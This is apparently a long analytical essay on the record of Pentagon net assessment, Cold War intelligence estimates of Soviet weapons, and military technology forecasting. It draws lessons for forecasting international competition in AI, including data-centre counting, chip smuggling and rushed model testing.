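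CSBA reports that American and allied aircraft used more than 230,000 munitions in 1991, of which 8 per cent were guided, and fewer than 28,000 in 2003, of which about 65 per cent were guided. That comes to roughly 18,000 guided weapons in each war, so the guided share rose because the air forces dropped some 200,000 fewer unguided bombs. One panel of experts, working from the 1991 results, estimated that a guided weapon was twelve to twenty times as effective for each target destroyed, which helps explain how the air forces could manage with so many fewer bombs.

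By Krepinevich's own definition, however, this was not yet a revolution, because the armed forces were mostly using new weapons to fight in familiar ways. In 2003 he compared the celebrated campaign in Afghanistan, where small teams on the ground directed air strikes, with 1972, when a few American advisers used air power to stop an offensive by North Vietnam, a much stronger enemy. He had also warned in 1992 that organisations would be the hardest thing to change, and CSBA gives an example. By 2005 an American programme had apparently developed a small weapon that could circle an area and find its own target, which would have reduced the need to know the target's exact location. Senior air force officers were uneasy about autonomous weapons, and the service dropped the programme.

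### Who would copy it, and when

The office and its circle were most wrong about how quickly the new way of fighting would spread. In a 1993 memorandum, Marshall described long-range precision strike as the coming dominant approach for major powers, and many American observers assumed that other countries would soon adopt it, but they did not. In 2011, nearly two decades later, Watts found that the United States was still the only country able to carry out such strikes around the world. In *The Evolution of Precision Strike*, Watts (2013) called this lack of change perhaps the most striking fact about the development of precision strike.

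Whether the weapons had spread depends on how one defines them. At about the same time, Mahnken (2011) wrote in *Weapons* that other countries and armed groups were already acquiring precision weapons. Watts agreed that shorter-range ones were spreading, but he classed a strike as long-range if it needed a network that could find and hit a target almost at once. By that definition, the 1991 air strike on a telephone exchange in Baghdad was short-range, because planners knew in advance where the building was. A strike by a drone over Pakistan that takes its orders by satellite from Nevada is long-range, although the missile flies only a few miles.

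The war in Ukraine is the first long conflict in which both armies have many precision weapons. Defense One's *Former head of ‘Pentagon’s think tank’ joins Anthropic* reports that Ukraine has used drones to destroy expensive Russian ships and air defences. That supports what Krepinevich wrote about large ships and the growing danger to anything an enemy can find. But he expected high costs and the difficulty of linking complex systems to keep most states out of the competition, and cheap drones have weakened both barriers. He also didn't expect the front to barely move for long stretches. His colleague John Stillion came closer in the 2010 CSBA review, where he suggested a comparison with the decades before 1914, when industrial weapons first gave quick victories against armies that lacked them and then produced trench warfare once both sides had them.

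The expected date also kept moving later. In 1992 Krepinevich thought the change would probably take another 10 to 20 years, "or longer". Eleven years later, he called the revolution unfinished. In 2010 the CSBA review's best guess was that American forces would have to adapt within 15 to 20 years, and in 2011 Watts described changes he expected by 2040 to 2050. Some of the shift is justified, because the later forecasts were about what would happen once rivals had the weapons too. But because the original forecast included "or longer", no date could prove it wrong.

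Some of the forecast also described what its own readers might do. Krepinevich wrote for the officials who bought American weapons, and later said his assessment had led to calls to transform the armed forces. If those officials bought more precision weapons partly because of it, the rising share of guided bombs is evidence of the office's influence as well as its foresight. Claims about what other countries would do are a harder test, and the record on those is weaker.

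### China and Asia

Few people in Washington thought of China as a future threat in the 1990s, according to CNAS's *The Pentagon’s Endangered Brain Trust* (2025), a defence of the office. Marshall's analysts paid increasing attention to China's leaders and concluded that those leaders intended to build the capacity to overturn the American-led international order. In the early 2000s, Marshall's strategic review for Donald Rumsfeld, then defence secretary, called for more attention to Asia, particularly China. The Wall Street Journal review credits Marshall with originating the later American "pivot to Asia".

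The 1992 assessment lacked this foresight and did not single out China as the country to watch. In it, Krepinevich sorted countries by whether they had the money, people and technology to join the new military competition. He put Japan and Germany in the top group and China in the next, with others including India, Israel and perhaps Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and Ukraine. He was ranking countries by their ability to compete, not their desire to, and he noted that America's rich allies had little reason to do so. He also wrote that China might become a full competitor within twenty years, which was a reasonable guess.

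He did better on the kind of force that China would build. He expected weaker states to use sensors, mines and missiles to deny an enemy the use of nearby seas, which is easier than controlling them. After the United States sent aircraft carriers towards Taiwan during the 1995–96 crisis, China began to develop a ballistic missile that could hit a carrier, and by 2010 it was testing one. Desch objects in The National Interest that this is ordinary asymmetric warfare, which weaker powers have always used, and that it does not fit Marshall's idea of a military revolution. China's approach fits the 1992 text well enough, although Krepinevich mostly had smaller states in mind.

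Desch has a better point when he says that many other strategists saw the Chinese threat without Marshall's help. He also thinks that Marshall's preoccupation with China and the military revolution led him to ignore terrorism before September 2001. The 1992 assessment did include a hostile "Streetfighter State" that would use terrorism and insurgency against the United States. But this adversary was a state with a government and territory to attack, unlike the group that carried out the September 11 attacks.

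### A record told by admirers

The main account of the office is *The Last Warrior*, a book about Marshall by Krepinevich and Watts, who had both worked for him. Desch, whose article is a review of the book, reports that their think tank, CSBA, received about 40 per cent of its budget, almost $3 million a year, from Marshall's office. He also looked for mentions of Marshall in less friendly sources. A standard history of RAND's early years has none, and of the defence secretaries Marshall served, only Harold Brown and Rumsfeld mention him in their memoirs, Brown just in passing.

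Some of Desch's criticisms concern consistency. Marshall had long argued that internal politics shaped Soviet forces far more than American actions did, but in 1999 he declared that "every action creates a reaction". Desch also asks why Marshall wanted such an urgent arms competition if he knew that the Soviet economy was in trouble. Marshall's admirers answer that a weak Soviet economy was the best reason to compete, because the Soviets would run out of money first. That answer is harder to reconcile with his advice in 1972 to treat the competition, which ended nineteen years later, as endless for planning purposes.

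Krepinevich and Watts credit Marshall with several other good calls, including his prediction that the United States would beat Iraq easily in 1991. They say the public record is thin because the office wrote mostly classified work for one reader, the secretary of defense, so even people inside the Pentagon knew little of what it had done. That is a fair explanation, but outsiders still can't tell what the missing evidence would show.

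The National Interest reported in 2014 that the office had produced about twenty-five net assessments, of which the public could read only the one from 1992. Suppose, generously, that each of the three famous successes corresponds to one assessment. If nobody knows how the other twenty-two turned out, the success rate could be anything from 12 to 100 per cent. People remember the three successes while the failures remain classified, and three out of twenty-five would not be remarkable anyway. An office with only a one-in-five chance of a striking success on each assessment would have at least three about 90 per cent of the time.

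Even the published assessment is hard to score, because Krepinevich used words such as "likely" and "perhaps" instead of numbers. His claim about a future Iraq, which uses "almost certainly", is about as close as he came to a probability. Nobody can calculate a Brier score from these words, and two fair-minded readers could mark the table above quite differently.

### One reader, and then none

Marshall insisted that his office report directly to the secretary of defense. CNAS explains that this kept other parts of the Pentagon from blocking or softening the office's findings. But it also made the office's influence depend heavily on the interest of one busy official who might soon leave. Krepinevich said that senior defence officials rarely force the armed services to change partly because their tenures are short. Even an interested secretary was not always enough, as when the chiefs of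 the armed services resisted Marshall's review for Rumsfeld.

Marshall retired in 2015, and James Baker, a retired air force officer, replaced him. The office had about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million, much of which went to outside contractors. In February 2025 Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican, wrote to the new defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask whether the Pentagon still needed the office. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* reports that Grassley suspected financial waste and asked for details of the office's net assessments since 2007 and of ten years of its contracts. The office could show the public little in reply because its work was secret.

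On 13 March 2025 Hegseth ordered the office closed. He had its staff moved to other jobs and its contracts cancelled, but he also asked for a plan within thirty days to rebuild it around his priorities. In October 2025 the department brought back a smaller version, according to Defense One. An office that looks twenty or thirty years ahead is easy to cut because closing it does no visible damage for a long time. The closure also interrupted the institutional memory that Marshall's forty-two years in the job had provided.

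Baker, whose office had studied AI and robotics in 2016, joined the AI company Anthropic in May 2026 as a "strategist-in-residence". He is to lead work on how AI affects American institutions and the competition with China. Someone trained in net assessment may well see things that engineers miss. But Baker now works for one of the competitors, and Marshall had separated diagnosis from strategy partly so that analysts would have no stake in the answer.

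### What an AI forecaster can take from this

The record of net assessment gives AI forecasters reason to use it to find neglected questions, but very little reason to trust it for dates. Marshall asked what Soviet defence really cost when the official answer was badly wrong, and he took Soviet military theorists seriously when few Americans were thinking about the same subject. Reading what rivals write about one's own technology takes little effort, and people who study the competition over AI can do it too.

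The 1992 assessment and its followers were right about what the technology could do, too optimistic about how soon armed forces would reorganise around it, and wrong about how soon rivals would copy it. A forecaster who expects AI to shift the balance of power should therefore estimate separately when the capability will exist, when armed forces will use it well, and when their rivals will have it. Software can spread faster than satellites and missiles, so the gaps between these dates may be shorter for AI, but the forecaster should estimate the gaps rather than assume they will be shorter.

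AI companies' forecasts about their own products need the same caution as the Pentagon's forecast about precision bombs, because a company that predicts a capability is often also spending money to build it. Its forecasts about what competitors and governments will do are a better test of its judgement.

The office could have avoided most of the trouble with scoring its record. In 1992 Krepinevich could have written down, without revealing any secrets, the probability that a second country would be able to carry out precision strikes around the world by 2012. A few dozen forecasts like that would have helped later defence secretaries judge how far to trust the office, and would have given it a record to show Senator Grassley.

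## How well have governments estimated their rivals' secret programmes?

Andrew Marshall's office relied on intelligence agencies for much of what it knew about Soviet weapons. The CIA has since declassified many of its estimates, so historians can compare them with what the Soviets built. American analysts made large errors in both directions. They expected the first Soviet atomic bomb about four years later than it came, then predicted hundreds of bombers and missiles that the Soviets never built. In the 1960s, they missed about half of the missiles the Soviets did build.

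Garthoff, a former CIA estimator, reviews the record in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. Most of the figures below are his. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) could reach the United States from Soviet territory, while medium-range weapons could reach only Europe and Asia.

| Date of estimate | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1948 | First Soviet atomic bomb, most probably in mid-1953 | Tested on 29 August 1949 | Four years late |
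| 1955–57 | 700–800 heavy bombers | Never more than 150, plus about 50 used as tankers | Far too high |
| 1954–57 | About 700 medium jet bombers by 1958, then no growth | More than twice that by 1960 | Far too low |
| December 1957 | Up to 500 ICBMs by mid-1961 | 4 | Far too high |
| February 1960 | 250 medium-range missile launchers by mid-1961, then no growth | 709 by 1964 | Far too low |
| October 1964 | 400–700 ICBM launchers by mid-1970 | 1,371 | Far too low |
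| December 1976 (Team B) | About 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984 | 235 | Far too high |

### The first Soviet atomic bomb

In October 1946 American analysts judged that the Soviets would produce a bomb between 1950 and 1953. That range missed by only a few months, but the analysts moved the date later as they learned more. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) remarks that the projections became "more precise but less accurate". The analysts heard, for example, that the Soviet leadership had been "seriously disturbed by the lack of progress" in the summer of 1947, according to the 1948 text in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*. By 1948 they considered mid-1950 the earliest remotely possible date.

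Five days before the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, CIA analysts repeated their estimate that it would have one in 1953. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, reports that they did so again after the test, three days before President Truman announced it. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, had expected the Soviets to need 20 years, and Truman had thought they would never build one, according to War on the Rocks.

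The analysts' main mistake concerned uranium. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had very little good ore, and the United States and Britain had bought up most of the supply elsewhere and restricted exports of equipment. Then in early 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviets 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year. The only use for that much pure calcium was to extract uranium metal, and the shipments were enough to produce about 60 tons of metal a month.

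In June 1947 the analysts wrote that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but they concluded that the Soviets could not have enough ore to run them. They trusted their estimate of Soviet ore over direct evidence of what Soviet factories were consuming. The estimate was wrong because the Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals.

They then based their estimate of Soviet progress on the American bomb project. They assumed that the Soviets had at best a small test reactor, like the one the Americans had started in December 1942, and could go no faster from there than the Americans had. That gave January 1950 as the "absolute lower limit" for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviets had one four months earlier. As Steury points out, the American timetable did not account for Soviet spies, captured German scientists, or the great advantage of knowing that a bomb would work.

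### The bombers and missiles that never came

At an air display in 1955, the Soviets apparently flew the same ten Bison heavy bombers past the reviewing stand more than once. CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* explains that observers thought they saw at least 20, then doubled that to allow for aircraft under repair or elsewhere. Analysts took the resulting estimate of as many as 40 bombers as a sign that a crash programme had started.

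The larger numbers came from an argument about what the Soviets must want. In March 1956 the estimators admitted that their evidence was incomplete and that they were relying partly on judgements of how Soviet leaders "may assess their future requirements". They reasoned that the Soviets needed many long-range bombers to be able to destroy American nuclear forces. In the same document they warned that the Soviets might concentrate on missiles instead, which is what the Soviets did.

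The people who knew about the bombers' unreliable engines could not tell RAND. Bracken adds that the Pentagon officials who read RAND's studies had no reason to suspect anything was missing, so they relied on a false premise when they judged how much risk the United States could take. More analysis by RAND would not have helped, because another office held the information it needed.

American U-2 spy planes ended the bomber-gap scare by photographing Soviet territory in the summer of 1956. The CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap* reports that the pictures disproved the US Air Force's claim that the Soviets had almost 100 Bison bombers. Forecasts took longer to fall. In 1957 the estimators still expected 250 to 450 heavy bombers and tankers by 1959, and a year later they expected 100 to 150, according to *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*.

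By then Americans were worrying about missiles. Before 1957, the estimators expected the first Soviet ICBMs to be ready for use in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. After the Soviets tested an ICBM and launched the Sputnik satellite in late 1957, the estimators panicked and changed the date to 1958 or 1959. The new dates were too early because the estimators had reacted to dramatic events that provided little evidence about missile production.

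The agencies also drew opposite conclusions from the same facts. For a long period in 1958 and 1959 the Soviets stopped testing their ICBM. Air Force intelligence concluded that the missile worked and was already in mass production. Analysts at the CIA, the Army and the Navy thought the missile had problems, and they were right. The Air Force, which was asking for money for its own bombers and missiles, gave the highest estimates throughout. As late as June 1961 it expected up to 1,450 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1966, a number the Soviets did not reach until 1971. British analysts, who had very similar raw intelligence, estimated ICBMs more accurately but did poorly on medium-range missiles.

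American analysts made that second mistake too. In the 1950s and early 1960s they overestimated the weapons that could reach the United States and underestimated the ones that could reach only Soviet neighbours. Garthoff blames mirror-imaging. American planners cared most about intercontinental war and regarded Europe and Asia as "peripheral", but the Soviets had American and NATO nuclear forces close to their borders. In 1963 the estimators admitted that they struggled to understand why the Soviets put so much into shorter-range weapons, and suggested that Soviet strategic thinking lagged behind.

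### Too low, then too high again

After satellite photographs disproved the missile gap in 1961, American estimators went from overestimating the Soviet ICBM force to underestimating its growth. Their short-term forecasts were good. In 1963 they expected 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964, according to the text published by the State Department, and the Soviets had 209. But for six years their longer-term forecasts were too low. In 1965 they expected at most 1,000 launchers by 1975, when the Soviets had 1,601. According to CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, the longer-term forecasts were too low by about as many missiles as the earlier estimates had been too high, but the error was a much smaller share of the Soviet force.

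The estimators had assumed that the Soviets wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack, and that a few hundred protected ones would be enough. Garthoff finds this hard to understand, because the United States also wanted mainly to deter and had decided on more than 1,000. The estimators attributed an American theory to the Soviets but overlooked that the United States itself had planned more missiles than the theory required. Embarrassment over the missile gap may also have made them wary of high estimates, although its effect is hard to separate from that of the theory.

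In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the University of Chicago, accused the Pentagon of systematically underestimating Soviet missile deployments. He was right about the ICBM forecasts of the 1960s. *How We Got Oversold on Overkill* (Cahn 1993), a critical account by a former arms-control official, describes how conservatives then used the charge to attack the CIA's current estimates. President Ford's intelligence advisers proposed that outsiders examine the same secret data and write a rival assessment. The CIA's director refused in 1975, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976.

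Three outside panels examined Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. The name Team B usually refers to the panel on objectives, which the Harvard historian Richard Pipes chaired. Its members concluded that the Soviets were seeking a superiority that would let them fight and win a nuclear war, and might expect to have it within ten years. They forecast more than twice as many Backfire bombers as the Soviets built, and a mobile missile defence that never appeared. When they found no evidence that the Soviets were developing a new way to detect submarines without using sound, they treated the lack of evidence as a worrying sign, which meant that no finding on the question could have reassured them.

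The argument over the accuracy of Soviet missiles mattered because only accurate missiles could destroy American missiles in their underground silos. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, tested American figures against Soviet documents that became available after the Cold War. The figures below are the distance from the target within which half the warheads would land.

| Soviet multiple-warhead missiles | American estimate | Soviet figure |
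|---|---|---|
| First generation, before Team B | 470 m | 650–700 m |
| First generation, after Team B | 400 m | 650–700 m |
| Improved versions, tested from 1977 | 220–280 m | 350–400 m |

The CIA was already overestimating Soviet missiles when Team B, a panel of outsiders, accused it of complacency, and the later estimates were even less accurate. Podvig calculates that the Soviets barely had the ability to destroy American missile silos in 1991 that American intelligence had credited them with a decade earlier. He and Garthoff disagree about how much Team B was to blame. Garthoff thinks new evidence, rather than the panel's arguments, changed the official estimates.

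Pipes (1986) defended himself in *Team B* by complaining that critics attacked the panel's motives and never asked whether its main conclusion was true. The complaint was fair at the time. Since then, senior Soviet officers have testified that they did not seek the ability to strike first, and Podvig's documents support them, though Garthoff concedes that nobody can fully settle what Soviet leaders believed. *From the Archives* (National Institute for Public Policy, 2025) still credits Team B with showing the CIA the dangers of mirror-imaging and of studying each weapon in isolation. The CIA did have both habits, and it had just had to double its estimate of Soviet military spending. But Team B replaced one unproven assumption about Soviet aims with another, and its corrections always made the Soviet Union look more dangerous.

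Caspar Weinberger, who oversaw the military build-up of the 1980s, later defended assuming the worst: "You should always use a worst-case analysis in this business." A planner can reasonably prepare for the worst case, but if an analyst reports it as the likely case, the planner adds a margin of safety to an estimate that already contains one.

### How accurate are ordinary intelligence forecasts?

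Famous errors are a poor sample for judging the accuracy of intelligence estimates, because people remember them for being wrong. Abbot Smith, a senior CIA estimator, wrote in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* that trainees always asked him about the estimators' track record, and that his answer was "usually vague and unconvincing".

In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts from one Canadian intelligence unit's reports, each with a numerical probability, against what had happened. The analysts did very well, with about 94 per cent of the forecasts on the right side of 50 per cent. They were somewhat underconfident, whereas the NATO officials in Friedman's survey were overconfident. The difference may be because the Canadians wrote about regions they studied full-time and had colleagues review their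 drafts. But they also chose what to forecast, and mostly looked no more than a year ahead. Barnes had also managed the unit, so he was assessing his own staff's work.

The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, ran a more demanding test from 2011 to 2015. University teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for several hundred questions about world events, most of which would resolve within a year. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers and measured their accuracy with Brier scores. Each year they put the top 2 per cent into small groups and called them superforecasters. The superforecasters mostly remained accurate in later years, so luck alone cannot explain their scores. In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead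 than the other volunteers were 100 days ahead.

These results may not carry over to forecasts of ten or twenty years. Few governments or borders change within a few months, so a forecaster who expects little change will usually be right. Volunteers who get scores every few weeks can also correct their habits, which a person making twenty-year forecasts cannot do. The missile estimates of the 1960s show how much the horizon matters. The same people, using the same satellite photographs, were right about the next year and wrong by half about the next six years. The photographs could show silos under construction but not ones that Soviet leaders had yet to order.

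Tetlock and colleagues have also scored forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to borders. Expertise can therefore help over decades, at least where change is slow and requires a large industrial effort. This gives some hope for forecasts of data centres, but less for forecasts of new ideas in AI.

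### What outsiders can count in AI

By the 1970s American intelligence had a good count of Soviet missiles but still misjudged their accuracy. Outsiders who study a rival's AI programme can similarly count much of the equipment, but its value depends on things they cannot see.

Large data centres are hard to hide, because they need land, cooling equipment and as much electricity as a city. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI began to publish estimates of the largest American sites from satellite images and building permits. But when Konstantin Pilz and colleagues listed 500 AI supercomputers that year in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, they estimated that their list covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing power. Photographs also cannot show whether the chips inside a building are training a new model or running an existing one for customers.

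AI chips are much harder to count after smugglers have sold them than at the factory. In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of CNAS estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In 1948 American analysts assumed, partly because export controls existed, that the controls were holding back the Soviet bomb. An analyst who makes the same assumption about AI chips could be wrong about the number smuggled by a factor of ten or more.

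Published models give the best evidence because anyone with access can test them. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, outsiders could measure its abilities within days, but they could not check what it had cost. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run of the model R1 was built on cost about $5.6 million. It had stated that this excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people repeated the figure as the full cost.

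A released model also shows only the minimum its developer can do. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that it would not release a model of that ability for several months. If OpenAI had kept the result secret, a rival who tested only its public products would have underestimated it.

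Better algorithms are the hardest advance to detect, because they may exist only in code and in the heads of a few researchers. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a secret one-year lead in algorithms is equivalent to having 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, times as much computing power. Counting chips could therefore fail to reveal that two countries with equal numbers of them differ greatly in AI capability.

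The old causes of error can all recur with AI. American analysts may assume that Chinese companies share American companies' goals and will reach them by the same route, just as analysts in 1947 assumed that the Soviets would follow the American path to a bomb. Company researchers know about unreleased models unknown to government analysts, who in turn have intelligence that they cannot share with companies. After a surprise such as R1, forecasters may overrate the next rival model, as estimators overrated Soviet missiles after Sputnik.

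### How a false lead can start a real race

Garthoff's most serious criticism of the estimators is that they treated the Soviet threat as fixed. They hardly considered that American forces, built partly in response to their estimates, would affect what the Soviets built next. Worst-case estimates seemed prudent because the only apparent cost of guessing too high was some wasted money.

The missile gap was false, but the United States went on to build more than 1,000 ICBMs. It added 1,060 long-range bombers and missile launchers between 1963 and 1967, and the Soviets added 1,050 between 1968 and 1972. The similar totals do not prove that the American buildup caused the Soviet one, and Marshall thought that internal politics explained Soviet purchases better than American actions did. Still, Garthoff thinks the Soviets would have wanted to match the United States for status alone. If he is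 right, American fears of a gap around 1960 were part of the reason one later came about.

The same thing could happen in months with AI. Suppose a company plans to test a new model for six months before release, and its closest rival is a year behind. If the company wrongly believes the rival is only two months behind, it may cut testing to two months. The rival sees the early release, concludes that it has no time for careful testing, and cuts its own. Both then release less-tested models, and each can point to the other's behaviour as proof that it was right to hurry.

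Rivals may encourage overestimates. The Soviets flew the same bombers past spectators twice to look stronger, which frightened the United States into building more bombers of its own. AI companies also have reason to exaggerate, because they want to attract investors and staff, and governments may do so for prestige.

Belief in the missile gap ended quickly once there was good evidence. In June 1961 US estimators still expected up to 400 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1964, but by September, after new satellite photographs, they had cut their figures sharply. The photographs could settle the question because ICBMs needed large launch sites. A data centre looks the same from above whether or not it is running an unreleased AI model, so a false belief about a rival's lead in AI could last much longer.

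## How do armed forces forecast technology, and how accurate are they?

Technology forecasters try to predict what anyone will be able to build. Physics is the same in every country, so a rival's secrecy hampers them less than it hampers intelligence estimators, who try to find out what that rival is building. Armed forces have relied mainly on expert panels, the Delphi method and trend extrapolation. Researchers who later checked long-range technology forecasts have reported success rates from 14 to 76 per cent, and much of that difference comes from what they counted as a success.

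### Asking experts

In late 1944, General Henry Arnold, who commanded the US Army Air Forces, asked the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán to work out what science could do for air power over the following decades. Von Kármán assembled a group of scientists and engineers, took several of them to Germany in 1945 to inspect laboratories and question their staff, and delivered a series of reports, *Toward New Horizons*, that December. The group expected aircraft to fly faster than sound, unmanned weapons to reach targets several thousand miles away, and missiles to steer themselves towards enemy aircraft. The United States had all of these within fifteen years.

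A panel's forecast depends heavily on who sits on it. In the same month, Vannevar Bush, who had directed American scientific research during the war, told a Senate committee that nobody would build an accurate 3,000-mile rocket for a very long time, but the first American ICBMs were ready in 1959. Von Kármán's group also had a reader who could act on its advice. The air force kept the group on as a permanent advisory board and paid for research facilities it had recommended, so the group helped bring about some of what it predicted, as Krepinevich may have done later. Arnold would have called that a success. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) also treats accuracy as desirable but not necessary for a forecast to succeed.

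RAND researchers designed the Delphi method to avoid two problems with expert meetings: junior people tend to defer to senior ones, and few people like to abandon a position they have just defended aloud. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) describes the best-known early exercise, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer ran with about eighty participants and four rounds of questionnaires. It covered six subjects, including future weapons. Participants first listed developments they thought possible in the next fifty years, then estimated when each would happen. Gordon and Helmer sent back the median date and the range that covered the middle half of the answers, and asked people outside that range to explain their answers or reconsider. Everyone could read the explanations, without names, before answering again.

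Suppose seven engineers estimate when an army will field an unmanned scout vehicle, and answer 2032, 2033, 2035, 2036, 2040, 2045 and 2060. The median is 2036, and the middle half runs from 2033 to 2045. The engineer who said 2060 explains that no vehicle can yet detect a ditch hidden by tall grass. If this persuades the two who said 2035 and 2036 to change their answers to 2041 and 2042, the median moves to 2041, even if the argument came from the most junior person in the group. But the answers would also converge if people moved towards the median to avoid explaining themselves, so agreement is poor evidence that the group is right.

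Gordon and Helmer's space panel expected a crewed landing on the Moon by about 1970 and one on Mars by the mid-1980s. The Moon landing came in 1969, very close to the forecast. The Mars forecast failed at least partly because the American government stopped paying for a Mars mission, which the panel could not have predicted from its knowledge of rockets.

Researchers have seldom checked Delphi forecasts over such long periods. One that was checked, a 1981 study of mental health care, predicted that nine developments would happen and nine would not. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that 13 of the 18 predictions (72 per cent) had proved correct thirty years later. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in twenty.

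### Extending a trend

If something has grown by the same percentage every year, a forecaster can extrapolate it with the formula

xₜ = x₀ × (1 + g)ᵗ

where x₀ is today's value, g is the yearly growth rate and t is the number of years. Suppose the computing power that fits into a missile has grown by about 40 per cent a year, but the true rate could be five percentage points higher or lower. The table shows how many times today's power the missile would have.

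| Yearly growth | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 4.5 | 20 | 404 |
| 40% | 5.4 | 29 | 837 |
| 45% | 6.4 | 41 | 1,688 |

Confusing 40% annual growth with 45% changes a five-year forecast by less than a fifth, but it roughly doubles or halves a twenty-year forecast because the error compounds every year. The ratio of 1.45 to 1.40 is about 1.036, which raised to the twentieth power is about 2.

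The same mistake has much less effect on a forecast of when something will happen. At 40 per cent growth, the missile has 837 times today's power after 20 years. It reaches that level after about 18 years at 45 per cent growth, and after a little over 22 at 35 per cent. An error that changes the predicted power by a factor of two therefore moves the predicted date by only about two years.

The most famous trend of this kind is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip. Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst at the Brookings Institution, recalls that in the 1990s people who expected a military revolution often cited it, with a doubling time of 18 to 24 months. Over twenty years, doubling every 24 months multiplies the starting figure by about 1,000, and doubling every 18 months multiplies it by about 10,000. *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution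 in Military Affairs, 2000-2020* (O'Hanlon, 2018) gives roughly 10 million transistors for a chip in 2000 and more than 1 billion for one in 2015. From the same starting point, the 24-month rate predicts 1.8 billion for 2015 and the 18-month rate predicts 10 billion, so the slower rate was much more accurate.

It is harder to measure a rifle's quality with a single number than to count the transistors on a chip. The energy of a bullet or arrow as it leaves the weapon has risen and fallen over the past thousand years without any clear pattern. In *Discovering a Regularity* (2019), Kott, Perconti and Leslie collected data on more than 120 infantry weapons, from medieval bows to assault rifles, and combined four properties of each: the speed and mass of the projectile, the effective range and the rate of fire. They used a computer to weight the properties so that the combined measure would follow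 a smooth curve. The resulting measure has grown faster than exponentially since about 1200, meaning that its growth rate has also risen.

If the curve continues, the best infantry weapon of 2050 will score about six times as high as the best one today. Kott and colleagues checked whether known research could deliver this, and found that faster and heavier bullets and computer-aided aiming would together provide almost exactly the required improvement. This close match depends on their assumption that better aiming would extend effective range by 70 per cent. They expected an extension of between 50 and 100 per cent, which would put the total improvement anywhere from about 4.5 times to about 9 times. The curve is also smooth partly because they chose the weights to make it smooth, and they warn that nobody could design a better rifle just by raising its score.

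Their warning against assuming simple exponential growth is more useful. An ordinary exponential curve also seemed to fit the data, but only by giving almost no weight to the rate of fire. That made no sense to anyone who knew about guns, because armies had worked for centuries to increase it.

### Five visions of 2020

The most encouraging evidence about long-range forecasts comes from a 2018 study by Kott and Perconti, then the chief scientist and the director of the US Army Research Laboratory. Both had a professional interest in the answer, because the laboratory has to decide now what research the army will need in decades. They searched for works from 1990 to 2000 that described the military technology of 2020, and kept the five that were specific enough to check: a news magazine article, a think-tank report, the findings of an army project called Army After Next, a book by O'Hanlon,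 and a thriller by an army intelligence officer, Ralph Peters. They left out Krepinevich's 1992 assessment because it gave no definite date.

Kott and Perconti drew 81 statements from these sources, mostly about ground warfare. One was that armies would use robotic ground vehicles as scouts, and another was that a soldier's helmet would carry a camera and send live video to a network. Ten senior army scientists judged the statements independently, with at least four judging each one. A statement counted as entirely true if, by 2020, someone somewhere in the world had proved a complete system in tests, offered it for sale, or used it in operations, even experimentally. Kott and Perconti chose this test because they wanted to judge only the forecast about engineering, and whether an army buys a weapon in quantity also depends on politics and money.

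Each statement received a score between 0 and 1, with partial credit for partly correct forecasts, and the average was 0.76. On two more generous measures, Kott and Perconti report that 66 of the 81 statements (81 per cent) were at least half right and that 72 (89 per cent) pointed to research that was still active and making progress. The last figure is the weakest evidence of accuracy, since a technology can remain promising for decades without arriving.

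The scores varied a great deal by type of technology:

| Type of technology | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sensors and collecting information | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons for targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and aircraft | 0.66 |
| Weapons for targets in direct view | 0.50 |

The top three types all involve handling information and averaged 0.87, while the other four averaged 0.65. If half-right forecasts count as correct, 36 of 38 information forecasts were correct, compared with 30 of 43 physical ones. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than one time in 200.

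Forecasts from a generation earlier show the same pattern. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they thought very likely by 2000. A panel convened by Albright (2002) for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* judged fewer than half of the forecasts to be good and timely, but about 80 per cent of those in computers and communications. Albright suggests that this was because computers were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so Kahn and Wiener had a trend to follow.

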